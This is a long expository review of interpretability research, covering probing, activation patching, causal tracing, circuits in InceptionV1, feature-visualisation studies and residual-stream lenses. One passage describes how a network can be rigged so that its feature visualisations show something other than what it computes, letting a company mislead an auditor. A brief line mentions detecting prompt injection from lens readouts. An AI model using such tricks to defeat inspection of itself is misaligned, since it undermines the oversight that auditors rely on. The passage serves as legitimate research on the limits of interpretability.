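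The deletion results also partly contradicted the neat order of layers. When BERT could see the word it had to predict, as in Tenney and colleagues' experiments, removing part-of-speech information hurt its predictions most at layer 11 of 12, although probes could detect part of speech at every layer. But deletion removes only what a linear probe can find, and it may also remove correlated information. Elazar and colleagues therefore called the deleted information an approximation of the property and warned against reading too much causation into the results. Sparse autoencoders, which find directions without labels, later faced the same demand for causal evidence.

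### What BERTology found in heads and layers

By 2020 there were so many studies of BERT that Anna Rogers, Olga Kovaleva and Anna Rumshisky reviewed them in *A Primer in BERTology*. Broadly, the studies found that word order matters most in the lower layers and that syntax is easiest to read in the middle ones. Hewitt and Manning's best results fit this pattern, coming from layer 7 of 12 in the smaller BERT and layers 15 and 16 of 24 in the larger one. Researchers agreed less about where to find meaning. Tenney and colleagues had found semantic information spread across nearly the whole network.

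The work on attention heads was closer to what circuits researchers later did. In 2019 Kevin Clark and colleagues catalogued the heads of BERT and found that many followed simple patterns, such as attending to the next token or to the markers that separate sentences. A few matched grammatical relations, for example by linking a verb's object to its verb, and one was good at linking expressions that refer to the same thing. The same year, Elena Voita and colleagues studied transformers trained to translate. They identified heads with specialised roles, then removed heads while trying to preserve translation quality. They could remove most heads with little loss, and the specialised ones were generally the last to be removed.

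Clark's evidence was correlational, while Voita tested whether the heads mattered by deleting them. Together, their results gave better reason to take some attention patterns seriously than the heat maps of earlier text classifiers had. But both teams mostly described heads one at a time. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the circuits researchers with an advance because they explained how pairs of heads work together.

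### Changing activations to find causes

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) analyzed the parts of a language model using an approach that medical statisticians have long used to separate the different routes by which a treatment works. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects their illness. The drug then has a direct effect on the illness and an indirect one through the aspirin. In the language model, changing a word in the prompt corresponded to changing the treatment, and a neuron or an attention head corresponded to the aspirin.

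Their case study was gender bias in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio y of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio was 13.1. The total effect of changing the word is the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. For any component z, one can then run the model with a mixture of the two prompts:

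- direct effect = y(prompt with "man", z as it was for "nurse") / y("nurse") − 1
- indirect effect = y(prompt with "nurse", z as it was for "man") / y("nurse") − 1

If setting one neuron to its "man" value raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, the neuron's indirect effect would be 1. Vig and colleagues averaged these effects over many prompts. A researcher can run the same model on the same sentence as often as necessary, whereas a doctor can never observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

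For attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", followed by either "was caring" or "was screaming", and changed "she" to "he". In the smallest standard GPT-2, intervening on ten heads had as much effect as intervening on all 144. Many of the other 134 also had effects, but in the opposite direction. Jesse Vig had picked out one of the three most influential heads a year earlier by looking at attention patterns, and this experiment supported his choice. The broad findings also held in two other models that predict the next word and, less strongly, in three that fill in hidden words, including BERT.

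Measuring an indirect effect is a form of activation patching. A common way to report the result of patching is the share of the original behaviour that the copied activation restores. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of", and its score for "Rome" minus its score for "Paris" is 3. With "Eiffel Tower" in place of "Colosseum", the difference is −1. The researcher runs the second prompt again but gives one attention head its activation from the first, and the difference rises to 2. The head has restored

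(2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4

or 75% of the gap. This doesn't make the head responsible for three quarters of the answer. If an earlier component passes the same information to the head, patching that component might also restore 75%, and the shares would add up to more than 100%. Researchers later patched many components and connections in this way to trace whole circuits.

Patching one component after another shows where something important happens. A related method, the interchange intervention, tests a specific hypothesis about what happens there. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explained it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers at some location L and then adds the third. To test this, researchers run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the activations at L with those from a run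 on (4, 5, 6). If L holds the sum of the first two numbers, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The hypothesis predicts an exact answer for every pair of inputs, and a single wrong answer counts against it. A probe can't test a hypothesis this way, and Geiger and colleagues built a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output.

They applied the method to the task of deciding how two sentences are logically related. For example, "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread" contradict each other. A BERT model reached 88.5% accuracy on the hardest version, and an LSTM reached 46.3%. The researchers had generated the examples with an explicit algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase, so they could check the models for its intermediate steps. The BERT model partly followed this structure, and the LSTM showed no sign of it.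 An earlier study of negation by Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, also found a partial match, which held only on subsets of the examples.

### Where does a model store a fact?

The best-known use of patching on a language model is in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues. They wanted to know where a model stores a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. In their method, causal tracing, they first run the model on a prompt that it correctly completes with "Seattle". They then run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle", so that it can no longer give the right answer. Finally, they restore the original activations one position and one layer at a time and record how much the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

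Activations in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name had a strong effect, and the MLP layers seemed to account for much of it. Meng and colleagues concluded that these MLP layers look up facts about the subject. They then changed the weights of one such layer so that the model gave a different location for the Space Needle, even when the question was rephrased. The edit's success seemed to confirm that they had found the right layers.

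In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work best in the layers where causal tracing gives the largest effects, as they should if tracing finds where a fact is stored. Across many facts, they found almost no relationship between tracing effects and editing success. Edits often succeeded in layers that tracing had not picked out, and the choice of layer to edit predicted success far better than the tracing result did.

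Causal tracing may still correctly identify which activations carry the fact on a given run. But an edit to the weights can succeed by overriding that information somewhere else, so a successful edit is weak evidence about where the fact was stored. This complicates efforts to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, because the place where patching has the largest effect may not be the best place to intervene.

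### The charge of rediscovery

When circuits researchers turned to transformers, the study of language models' internals was already an established academic field. Its main workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018, and the leading conference on language processing gave interpretability its own track in 2020. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the circuits researchers often came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning. Until mid-2023, they mostly shared their results on blogs, forums and chat servers, and at invitation-only workshops. Popular beginners' guides started their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so a new researcher could easily miss the earlier work.

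When the newcomers began to publish at academic conferences, language researchers complained that they were presenting old ideas as new. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that one paper had ignored about five years of work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Neel Nanda, a prominent circuits researcher, credited patching to Meng and colleagues in his 2022 guide, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to Vig's and Geiger's work two years earlier. Nanda also counted patching as mechanistic interpretability in the guide, but not the paper he credited with the idea.

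According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), the circuits researchers answered that their detailed explanations of mechanisms gave a deeper understanding of how models behave. Olah had set a demanding standard for such explanations before the dispute began. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he spoke of understanding part of a network well enough to write its weights by hand. He said the largest circuit anyone had understood that carefully had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

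Language researchers and circuits researchers did have different goals. A probe for parts of speech was not meant to explain how a model computes anything, and hardly anyone in the BERT literature tried to read an algorithm off the weights. The difference is smaller for the causal work, because Geiger and colleagues also wanted to know which algorithm a network had learned. But they started with a candidate algorithm and looked for it in the activations, whereas Olah started with the weights. Even with different goals, a circuits researcher who trains a probe needs a control task as a baseline as much as a linguist does.

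The division has since become hard to see. Many language researchers adopted the "mechanistic" label, and Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest, half seriously, that students, grants and free pizza were part of the reason. Geiger and Nanda helped organise a 2024 ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability. Elazar and Saphra are co-authors of Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey, which covers control tasks and amnesic probing alongside circuits and sparse autoencoders.

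## What did circuit analysis find in image classifiers?

To read an algorithm off a network's weights, a researcher has to know what the neurons at both ends of each weight detect. Olah, in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a conference talk from 2020, therefore divided reverse engineering into two steps: correctly understand all the neurons, then understand the weights that connect them. *Zoom In*, from the same year, made three claims that would justify so much work:

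- **Features** are the basic units of neural networks, and people can study and understand them.
- **Circuits** are also something people can study and understand.
- **Universality** holds: similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks.

Olah and colleagues called these claims speculative. They took the format from Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two of those survive in modern biology, and the other was badly wrong. Nearly all of the team's detailed evidence came from InceptionV1 and concerned features and circuits.

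### How to make a picture of what a neuron detects

Feature visualisation was the main tool for the first step. Like a saliency map, it uses a gradient, but to change the pixels rather than to score them. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes the procedure:

1. Choose a target, such as one neuron at one position, or the same neuron across all positions.
2. Start with an image of random noise, x.
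3. Run the network and compute the gradient of the neuron's activation a with respect to every pixel.
4. Change every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation: x ← x + η ∂a/∂x, where η sets the size of the step.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.

If brightening a pixel by 1 would raise the activation by 0.4, and η is 0.1, that pixel becomes brighter by 0.04.

In this plain form, the method mostly produces fine-grained noise that excites the neuron strongly but never occurs in photographs. Researchers therefore restrict the image. Some penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at every step, which removes noise but also weakens real edges. Others shift, rotate or resize the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. A third approach uses another network to keep the image realistic. This gives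 the most lifelike pictures but makes it hard to tell which network a detail came from.

A single visualisation of a neuron can be misleading. One looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and downward curves. When researchers generated several visualisations of the same neuron, optimising them to differ from one another, some had no eyes and one had upward curves. The neuron responded mostly to fur texture, and one of the photographs that activated it showed a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

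Despite these difficulties, synthetic images can be more informative than the photographs that excite a neuron most, because they can separate what causes a response from what usually accompanies it. For example, Olah showed a neuron whose top photographs were all of dog heads, though it might have been responding only to snouts. Its synthetic image contained a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as a head, which suggested that it responded to the whole head.

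### Seven lines of evidence for curve detectors

In 2020, researchers disagreed about whether neurons had understandable meanings. Most accepted that neurons in early layers detect edges, but many doubted claims that neurons detect ears or faces. Claims about curve detectors were more disputed than those about edges and less disputed than those about ears or faces. Curves are also easy to draw, so a researcher can test a supposed curve detector with as many artificial curves as necessary.

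One early layer of InceptionV1 has ten neurons that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves, and Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, reported many of the experiments:

1. Feature visualisation produces curves every time, even when the researchers reward the pictures for differing.
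2. The photographs that excite the neurons most contain curves at the expected orientation. For one neuron, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. When the neuron responded strongly, the image was reliably a curve.
3. Drawn curves work too, and the best raise the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Colour and brightness matter little, and straight lines and sharp corners don't produce strong responses.
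4. If a researcher gradually rotates a photograph that excites one neuron, its response fades and the neuron for the next orientation starts to respond.
5. The weights leading into the neurons amount to a sensible procedure for finding curves.
6. Later neurons that take input from the curve detectors respond to things that contain curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. Researchers who set all the weights by hand, following their own account of the procedure, got neurons that behave much like the originals.

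The evidence from photographs is strongest for high activations, which are rare. The neuron Cammarata studied is active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. Many of the weak responses came from images he had not labelled as curves. To estimate how much this matters, the team weighted images by activation, so one image with an activation of 400 counted as much as four with an activation of 100. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total response.

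Cammarata and colleagues attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. When they visualised what had driven the neuron on the disputed images, many contained subtle curves. They may be right, since Cammarata had looked at so many curves that he was seeing afterimages. But this explanation uses an interpretability tool to overrule a person's labels, and the remaining 45% leaves some doubt about what the weaker responses mean. The neurons are also fragile, since barely visible changes to a drawn curve could move the activation by several standard deviations. The ten neurons leave gaps in the range of orientations, which other neurons that respond to two orientations help to fill. In 2024, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* re-examined these detectors using sparse autoencoders.

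Of the seven tests, rebuilding the curve detectors by hand is the hardest to pass by accident. For *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, building up from edges to curves. On drawn curves, these neurons responded similarly to those in InceptionV1 across a range of radii and orientations. They handled colour and texture less well, so the program reproduced the core of the procedure but not everything the trained weights do.

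### Reading the weights between two curve detectors

The weights in a network's first layer are easy to interpret because they connect to pixels. A weight deeper in the network connects two neurons, so it is hard to interpret without knowing what both detect. Olah's team used feature visualisations much as programmers use variable names, to remind them what each neuron detected.

The full curve detectors take much of their input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before. A five-by-five grid of weights connects each early detector to each full detector. When the two have the same orientation, the positive weights trace the shape of the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The full detector thus adds up evidence for a short piece of curve, pointing the right way, at each place along the longer one. When the early detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along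 the curve are negative.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that seven cells of the grid trace an arch, each with a weight of 0.3, and that every activation is 1. An arch in the picture activates the early detector at all seven cells, which adds 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 to the full detector's total. A shape that matches the arch at only two cells adds 0.6. If an upside-down arch activates the opposite early detector at four cells with weights of −0.2, it subtracts 0.8.

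Convolution makes the weights much easier to interpret, because one small grid describes the connection between two detectors everywhere in the picture. The grid has the same spatial layout as the picture, so a curve in the weights looks like a curve. A researcher can also calculate exactly how much each earlier neuron contributed to a detector's total by multiplying that neuron's activation by its weight. Because this calculation covers only a single step, it avoids the disputes over saliency maps.

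The ten detectors use rotated versions of roughly the same weights, so someone who understands one of them largely understands the others. InceptionV1 computes many of these connections in two stages with a ReLU in between, but the published grids simplify this by multiplying the two stages together as if the ReLU were absent.

### Dog heads facing left and right

A higher-level circuit spans four layers and helps InceptionV1 recognise dogs from either side. Over three of these layers, the network has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Neurons in each pathway have negative weights to their counterparts in the other, which sharpens the contrast between left and right. Neurons at the end of the circuit receive positive input from both pathways, so they respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces.

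The grids show that position matters too. Neurons for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side of the neck. At the final step, the positive weights extend from the centre in a different direction for each orientation, so that the snout ends up in the same place. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced something so orderly, when the network could simply have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. They also noted that some connections bypass the two pathways, so the circuit is only part of how the network recognises heads.

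Olah reported one direct test, in which his team removed the neuron for right-facing heads with necks and the network then misclassified animals facing right. This supports the account of the dog-head circuit in the same way that removing an attention head supports a claim about the head's role. But there is much less evidence for this circuit than for curves. *Zoom In* promised a detailed article on it, including tests that would edit its weights, but the Distill thread ended without one.

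The same methods also revealed features that nobody had predicted. Some early neurons respond when one side of their region contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. These neurons puzzled the researchers at first, but such a contrast often marks the edge of an object against a blurred background. Unexpected features like these are some evidence that the researchers weren't only finding what they expected.

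### Cats, cars and the limits of single neurons

Other neurons had no single meaning. One neuron in a later layer of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Its visualisations contain cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it doesn't seem to detect a subtle property that cats and cars share. *Feature Visualization* had already described this neuron in 2017, and *Zoom In* called such neurons "polysemantic".

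Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships that can't be told apart from the weight alone. Olah and colleagues described this as a major challenge for their programme. They hoped either to unfold a network into one with purer neurons or to train networks without polysemantic neurons.

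The neuron that detects cars by their windows above and wheels below apparently responds to nothing else. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs, and has no dedicated car detector. The network had already separated cars from dogs one layer earlier, so an inability to separate them can't explain the mixing. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear together.

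Researchers had disagreed for years about whether single neurons were the right units to study. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that random directions in activation space seemed just as meaningful as single neurons. David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues got a different result in 2017 with Network Dissection, which replaces visual judgement with a score. The score measures how well the area of a picture where a neuron responds overlaps with areas that people have outlined, such as objects and materials. Single neurons matched a recognisable concept more often than random directions did. Olah and his co-authors had a similar experience, with random directions often looking interpretable but less often than neurons.

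By mid-2020, according to Olah, his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he said the largest circuit they understood in full detail had 50,000 parameters, which is less than 1% of the network's 6.8 million.

### Did the pictures help people predict neurons?

If feature visualisation shows what a neuron detects, people who see its images should be able to predict how the neuron will respond to a new one. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for a neuron and then chose which of two new photographs would strongly activate it. The references were either synthetic images from feature visualisation or photographs,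 and for contrast they included images that produced very low activations.

In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. They were also 3.7 seconds faster with photographs on the trials they got right. In the second experiment, 23 participants chose correctly 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. Choosing neurons with especially clear visualisations made no significant difference.

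Photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that people mainly want to know how a network handles real images. That is reasonable, but it doesn't address supporters' claim that synthetic images help separate causes from correlates.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested that claim. They took a photograph that strongly excited a neuron and made two copies, each with a greyish square covering a different part. In one copy the square reduced the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the neuron more. Someone who knew whether the neuron responds to a dog's eye or to its whole face should do well.

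The study recruited 323 people online. Those who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time, presumably because covering the main object in a photograph usually lowers the unit's activation. Accuracy rose to about 67% with synthetic images, and to 66% or 67% with photographs, photographs with everything but one patch blurred, or a mixture of photographs and synthetic images. Synthetic images therefore provided some causal information, but no more than the alternatives.

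In a larger study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether newer networks were easier to understand. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 neurons and similar units from nine image models. With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model. Neither bigger models nor more training data helped, and none of the newer models was easier to understand than InceptionV1. Photographs were more useful than synthetic images wherever the researchers compared the two.

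These scores came from an easy version of the task, which used the test images with the most extreme activations in ImageNet. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the task with test images from the 99th percentile of activations, which are still unusually high. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs and came close to guessing with synthetic images. Knowing what activates a neuron most told people much less about its behaviour on other images. The curve studies had avoided this problem by examining the whole range of activations.

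Researchers had tuned the tool's settings mainly on InceptionV1, so the team making the comparison had to devise an automatic way to choose settings for other models. For vision transformers, which process images with attention layers, the team found no generally accepted method and made no synthetic images.

### Visualisations that show the wrong thing

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations show almost anything. Suppose neuron F responds to feathers and neuron D to doughnuts. The method adds a classifier, E, whose output is 1 for photographs and 0 for the synthetic images that appear during feature visualisation. Three more neurons then combine these signals, with k a large constant:

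- B = ReLU(D − kE)
- C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))
- A = B + C

E is a classifier that outputs 1 on a photograph and 0 during visualisation. On a photograph, B is therefore zero and A has the same activation as F. During visualisation, C is zero and A has the same activation as D. A researcher who visualises A sees doughnuts, although on photographs A responds only to feathers. The classifier can easily distinguish the two kinds of input because visualisation starts from noise and never produces anything like a photograph.

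Geirhos and colleagues did this to every neuron in the last layer of InceptionV1, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change to the method, they could make a neuron's visualisation show the Mona Lisa. A different method, applied to a layer of ResNet-50, gave all 512 neurons nearly identical visualisations without changing accuracy. If a regulator relied on such visualisations to audit a company's model, the company could therefore choose what they showed.

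Ordinary networks contain no such traps, so the team also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They visualised the neurons for its output categories, fed the images back into the network, and compared the activations in each layer with those from real photographs. Through the first two thirds of the layers, a visualisation for one category was about as similar to photographs of that category as photographs of unrelated categories are to each other. The similarity rose only in the last third. An image can therefore activate the right output neuron even if the network processes it largely differently from real photographs.

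Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing which inputs give a function its highest and lowest values can't guarantee a better prediction of its value on other inputs than always guessing the midpoint. Like Bilodeau's theorem on saliency methods, this is a worst-case result. It rules out a guarantee for visualisation alone, but doesn't show that the pictures usually mislead. They still consider the pictures useful for forming hypotheses, and recommend confirming those hypotheses by other means.

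In the Distill paper *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues wrote that there was no substitute for looking at a neuron's responses to images from the dataset. Their case that the neurons detect curves does not depend on feature visualisation, because the neurons' responses to drawn curves, the weights and the handwritten circuit all support it independently. But they also wrote that a visualisation and some photographs usually reveal a neuron family's main function at a glance. They had expected to spend a week on the ten curve detectors but spent months. Nobody could study thousands of neurons that closely, so the figure of 3,000 understood neurons is probably based on much weaker evidence than the claim about curves.

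## What did the residual stream change?

Studying InceptionV1 one neuron at a time made sense because each layer takes its input directly from the neurons before it. Transformer layers read from the residual stream, a vector for each token that sums the token's embedding and the outputs of earlier layers. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues argued that the individual numbers in this vector need not mean anything, so researchers had to find something other than those numbers to study.

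### A vector that can be rotated

Suppose the stream has only two dimensions. A token's embedding is (1, 0) and one attention head adds (0, 2), so the sum is (1, 2). The unembedding has a direction for every token in the vocabulary, and the direction for "Rome" is (0.5, 1). The model's score for "Rome" is

(1 × 0.5) + (2 × 1) = 2.5

The embedding contributes 0.5 of this and the head contributes 2.

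Rotating all of these vectors by 90 degrees turns (x, y) into (−y, x). The embedding becomes (0, 1), the head's output (−2, 0) and the direction for "Rome" (−1, 0.5). The two contributions are still 0.5 and 2, but the first number in the stream has changed from 1 to −2. A full model can be rotated in the same way by rotating every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it. Since the rotated model behaves the same, the architecture doesn't give the first coordinate a meaning of its own.

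A ReLU would break this symmetry because it acts on each number separately. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) to (1, 1), the ReLU doesn't change it, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Elhage and colleagues say that activations have a privileged basis when something in the architecture, such as a ReLU, encourages features to line up with the axes. The neurons in a transformer's MLP layers have a privileged basis, but the residual stream does not. So it is reasonable to ask what an MLP neuron detects, but there is no similar reason to ask what the stream's 300th coordinate detects.

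Image models with skip connections, such as ResNets, also have running sums. But they apply a non-linear function either to the sum itself or each time a layer reads from it, so their axes remain special. Elhage and colleagues called the transformer's completely linear stream very unusual among neural networks.

### Why some coordinates stand out anyway

Real language models do not quite fit the argument that the residual stream's axes are arbitrary. Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than those of any other. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature should be spread over all of them.

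Elhage, Lasenby and Olah looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters (*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, 2023). They measured kurtosis, which describes how often a set of numbers contains extreme values. If features point in random directions, the numbers in a stream vector should follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same activations, so the original axes were special.

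They then tested possible causes:

- **Layer normalisation**, which rescales the stream each time a layer reads it, treats the coordinates slightly differently. A version that treats all directions alike left the outliers in place.
- **Rounding errors** in the computer's arithmetic might favour some axes. But rotating a trained model hardly changed its performance.
- **Some need for special axes** might exist in the network itself. But a model in which every layer read and wrote through its own random rotation learned just as well, and the kurtosis of its stream was almost exactly 3.

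That left Adam, the usual training algorithm, as the main suspected cause. Adam scales each parameter's update according to the recent size of that parameter's gradients, so its behaviour depends on the choice of axes. The team said it had not proved that Adam was responsible.

Later experiments gave much stronger evidence that Adam causes the privileged basis. In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained a small language model with plain gradient descent and found no privileged basis. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) nearly eliminated the outliers with a variant of Adam that computes its gradient statistics in rotated coordinates. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) isolated the effect in a small matrix-fitting problem. Rotating the starting point changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size, whereas gradient descent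 reached the same solution apart from rounding error.

The rotation argument is therefore correct about the architecture but does not account for training. An outlier coordinate may be a side effect of Adam, so its size alone is not evidence that it represents a concept.

### Splitting a score among components

The worked example split a score of 2.5 into 0.5 and 2 without giving any meaning to the coordinates. *Formulation*, a set of course notes by Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), describes the general version as moving the unembedding inside the sum. This means computing a score for each output and adding up the scores, instead of adding up the outputs and then computing the score. A model's raw score for a token is called a logit, so researchers call this method direct logit attribution.

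The circuits team had used the same arithmetic on single neurons in InceptionV1. In a transformer, the arithmetic covers every attention head and MLP layer at once, including the early ones, because they all add to the same vector. Unlike integrated gradients, it needs no baseline.

Layer normalisation complicates the calculation. It subtracts the vector's average, divides by a measure of the spread, and applies learned scales and offsets. Researchers can merge everything except the division into the neighbouring weights. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so researchers usually hold it fixed at its value from the actual run.

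A simpler form of normalisation, which only divides by the root mean square, shows what this leaves out. For (1, 2) the divisor is about 1.58. The score is also about 1.58, of which the embedding contributes 0.32 and the head 1.26. Removing the head leaves (1, 0), which has a smaller divisor, so the score is 0.71 rather than 0.32.

Direct attribution also misses indirect effects. If a head writes something that a later MLP layer uses to produce the answer, direct attribution assigns the effect to the MLP layer. Activation patching can detect the head's role.

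To trace such connections, Elhage and colleagues proposed virtual weights. A transformer stores no weight between a neuron in layer 3 and one in layer 20, but the connection exists, because the first writes to the stream and the second reads from it. The virtual weights between two layers are the product

W = W_in (later layer) × W_out (earlier layer)

Suppose a unit of activation in the earlier neuron adds (1, 2) to the stream, and the later neuron's input weights are (3, −1). The virtual weight is (1 × 3) + (2 × −1) = 1. Rotating the stream changes both lists of numbers but not the virtual weight. Virtual weights can therefore be read somewhat like the connections in InceptionV1, though they cover only the direct route between two layers. Elhage and colleagues extended the multiplication to routes that pass through attention heads.

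They preferred this to studying the stream itself because the stream is crowded. Each layer has about four MLP neurons per stream dimension, so halfway through a 50-layer model, 25 × 4 = 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions, and as many again have yet to read from it. With 10,000 dimensions, that is a million neurons before that point and a million after it. The information can fit only if it overlaps, which is the idea of superposition.

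Nothing clears the stream automatically, so whatever a layer adds stays there until another layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues found a few MLP neurons whose output weights pointed almost opposite to their input weights. They took this as a hint that these neurons remove the information they detect, though perhaps only in certain contexts.

### Three ways to read the stream

Other researchers read the stream directly, by converting it into words partway through the model. The three best-known methods differ in what they do to the vector h at a given layer before applying the model's own normalisation and unembedding, W_U:

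- logit lens: softmax(W_U norm(h))
- tuned lens: softmax(W_U norm(Ah + b))
- Jacobian lens: softmax(W_U norm(Jh))

In 2020, a blogger known as nostalgebraist proposed the logit lens, which reads a prediction from an intermediate layer as if the remaining layers added nothing. On GPT-2, this readout moved fairly steadily towards the model's final prediction from one layer to the next.

The logit lens worked much less well on some other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that on BLOOM and a small OPT model, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token. On GPT-Neo, it was also biased toward certain tokens regardless of the text. In most layers, its average distribution over tokens differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the average predictions of two Pythia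 models, one about 75 times larger than the other, differed by 0.0068 bits.

In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt, who co-developed the structural probe for syntax, objects to the usual justification for such methods. A late vector is a sum of the layers' outputs, but each output depends non-linearly on what came before. Adding something to the stream at layer 10 changes what layers 11 onwards add, in ways that can't be predicted from the sum. Hewitt concludes that the logit lens can't be assumed valid in advance and must be judged by its results. His objection is much weaker against direct attribution, which splits the final vector after all the layers have run.

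The tuned lens is meant to correct for the later layers that the logit lens skips. For each layer, Belrose and colleagues trained a matrix A and a vector b so that the readout matched the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The vector b can supply what later layers add on average, and A can translate between the ways different layers represent the same information. A also helps with outlier coordinates, which appear in only some layers and can distort the logit lens.

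On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted the final output better. Directions that strongly affected its readout also tended to affect the model's output. A detector using the sequence of readouts often had near-perfect accuracy at identifying prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a model's input.

But a readout trained to match the answer may show the answer too early. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One prompt required the model to identify Mars before answering "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the layers, whereas the logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red", but only in later layers. In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage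 over the logit lens came almost entirely from b, which is the same for every input, so good predictions there were not evidence that it had read anything from the stream.

Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, measures what the later layers do to the stream. Its matrix J is an average of gradients:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Each entry of J gives the average effect of a small change in one coordinate at the chosen layer on one coordinate at the final layer. The average covers a thousand prompts and includes effects on the current and later tokens. The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix.

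In the two-dimensional example, suppose that raising the first coordinate by 1 early on raises the second by 2 at the end, on average, and that each coordinate otherwise passes through unchanged. Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens gives "Rome" a score of 0.5 for the embedding (1, 0). The Jacobian lens first turns (1, 0) into (1, 2), so its score for "Rome" is 2.5.

On the Mars prompt, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". Gurnee and colleagues also tested the lenses on six sets of prompts with a known but unstated intermediate step. The Jacobian lens found these steps more reliably than the logit and tuned lenses on every set, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. On multi-step questions, deleting the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate step changed the model's output about twice as much as deleting the direction from either other lens.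 The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, and the tuned lens was the best. A researcher who wants to know when a model's answer settles may therefore still prefer the tuned lens, but it identifies intermediate steps poorly.

A single average may hide differences between contexts. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) therefore sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters and computes a separate J for each cluster.

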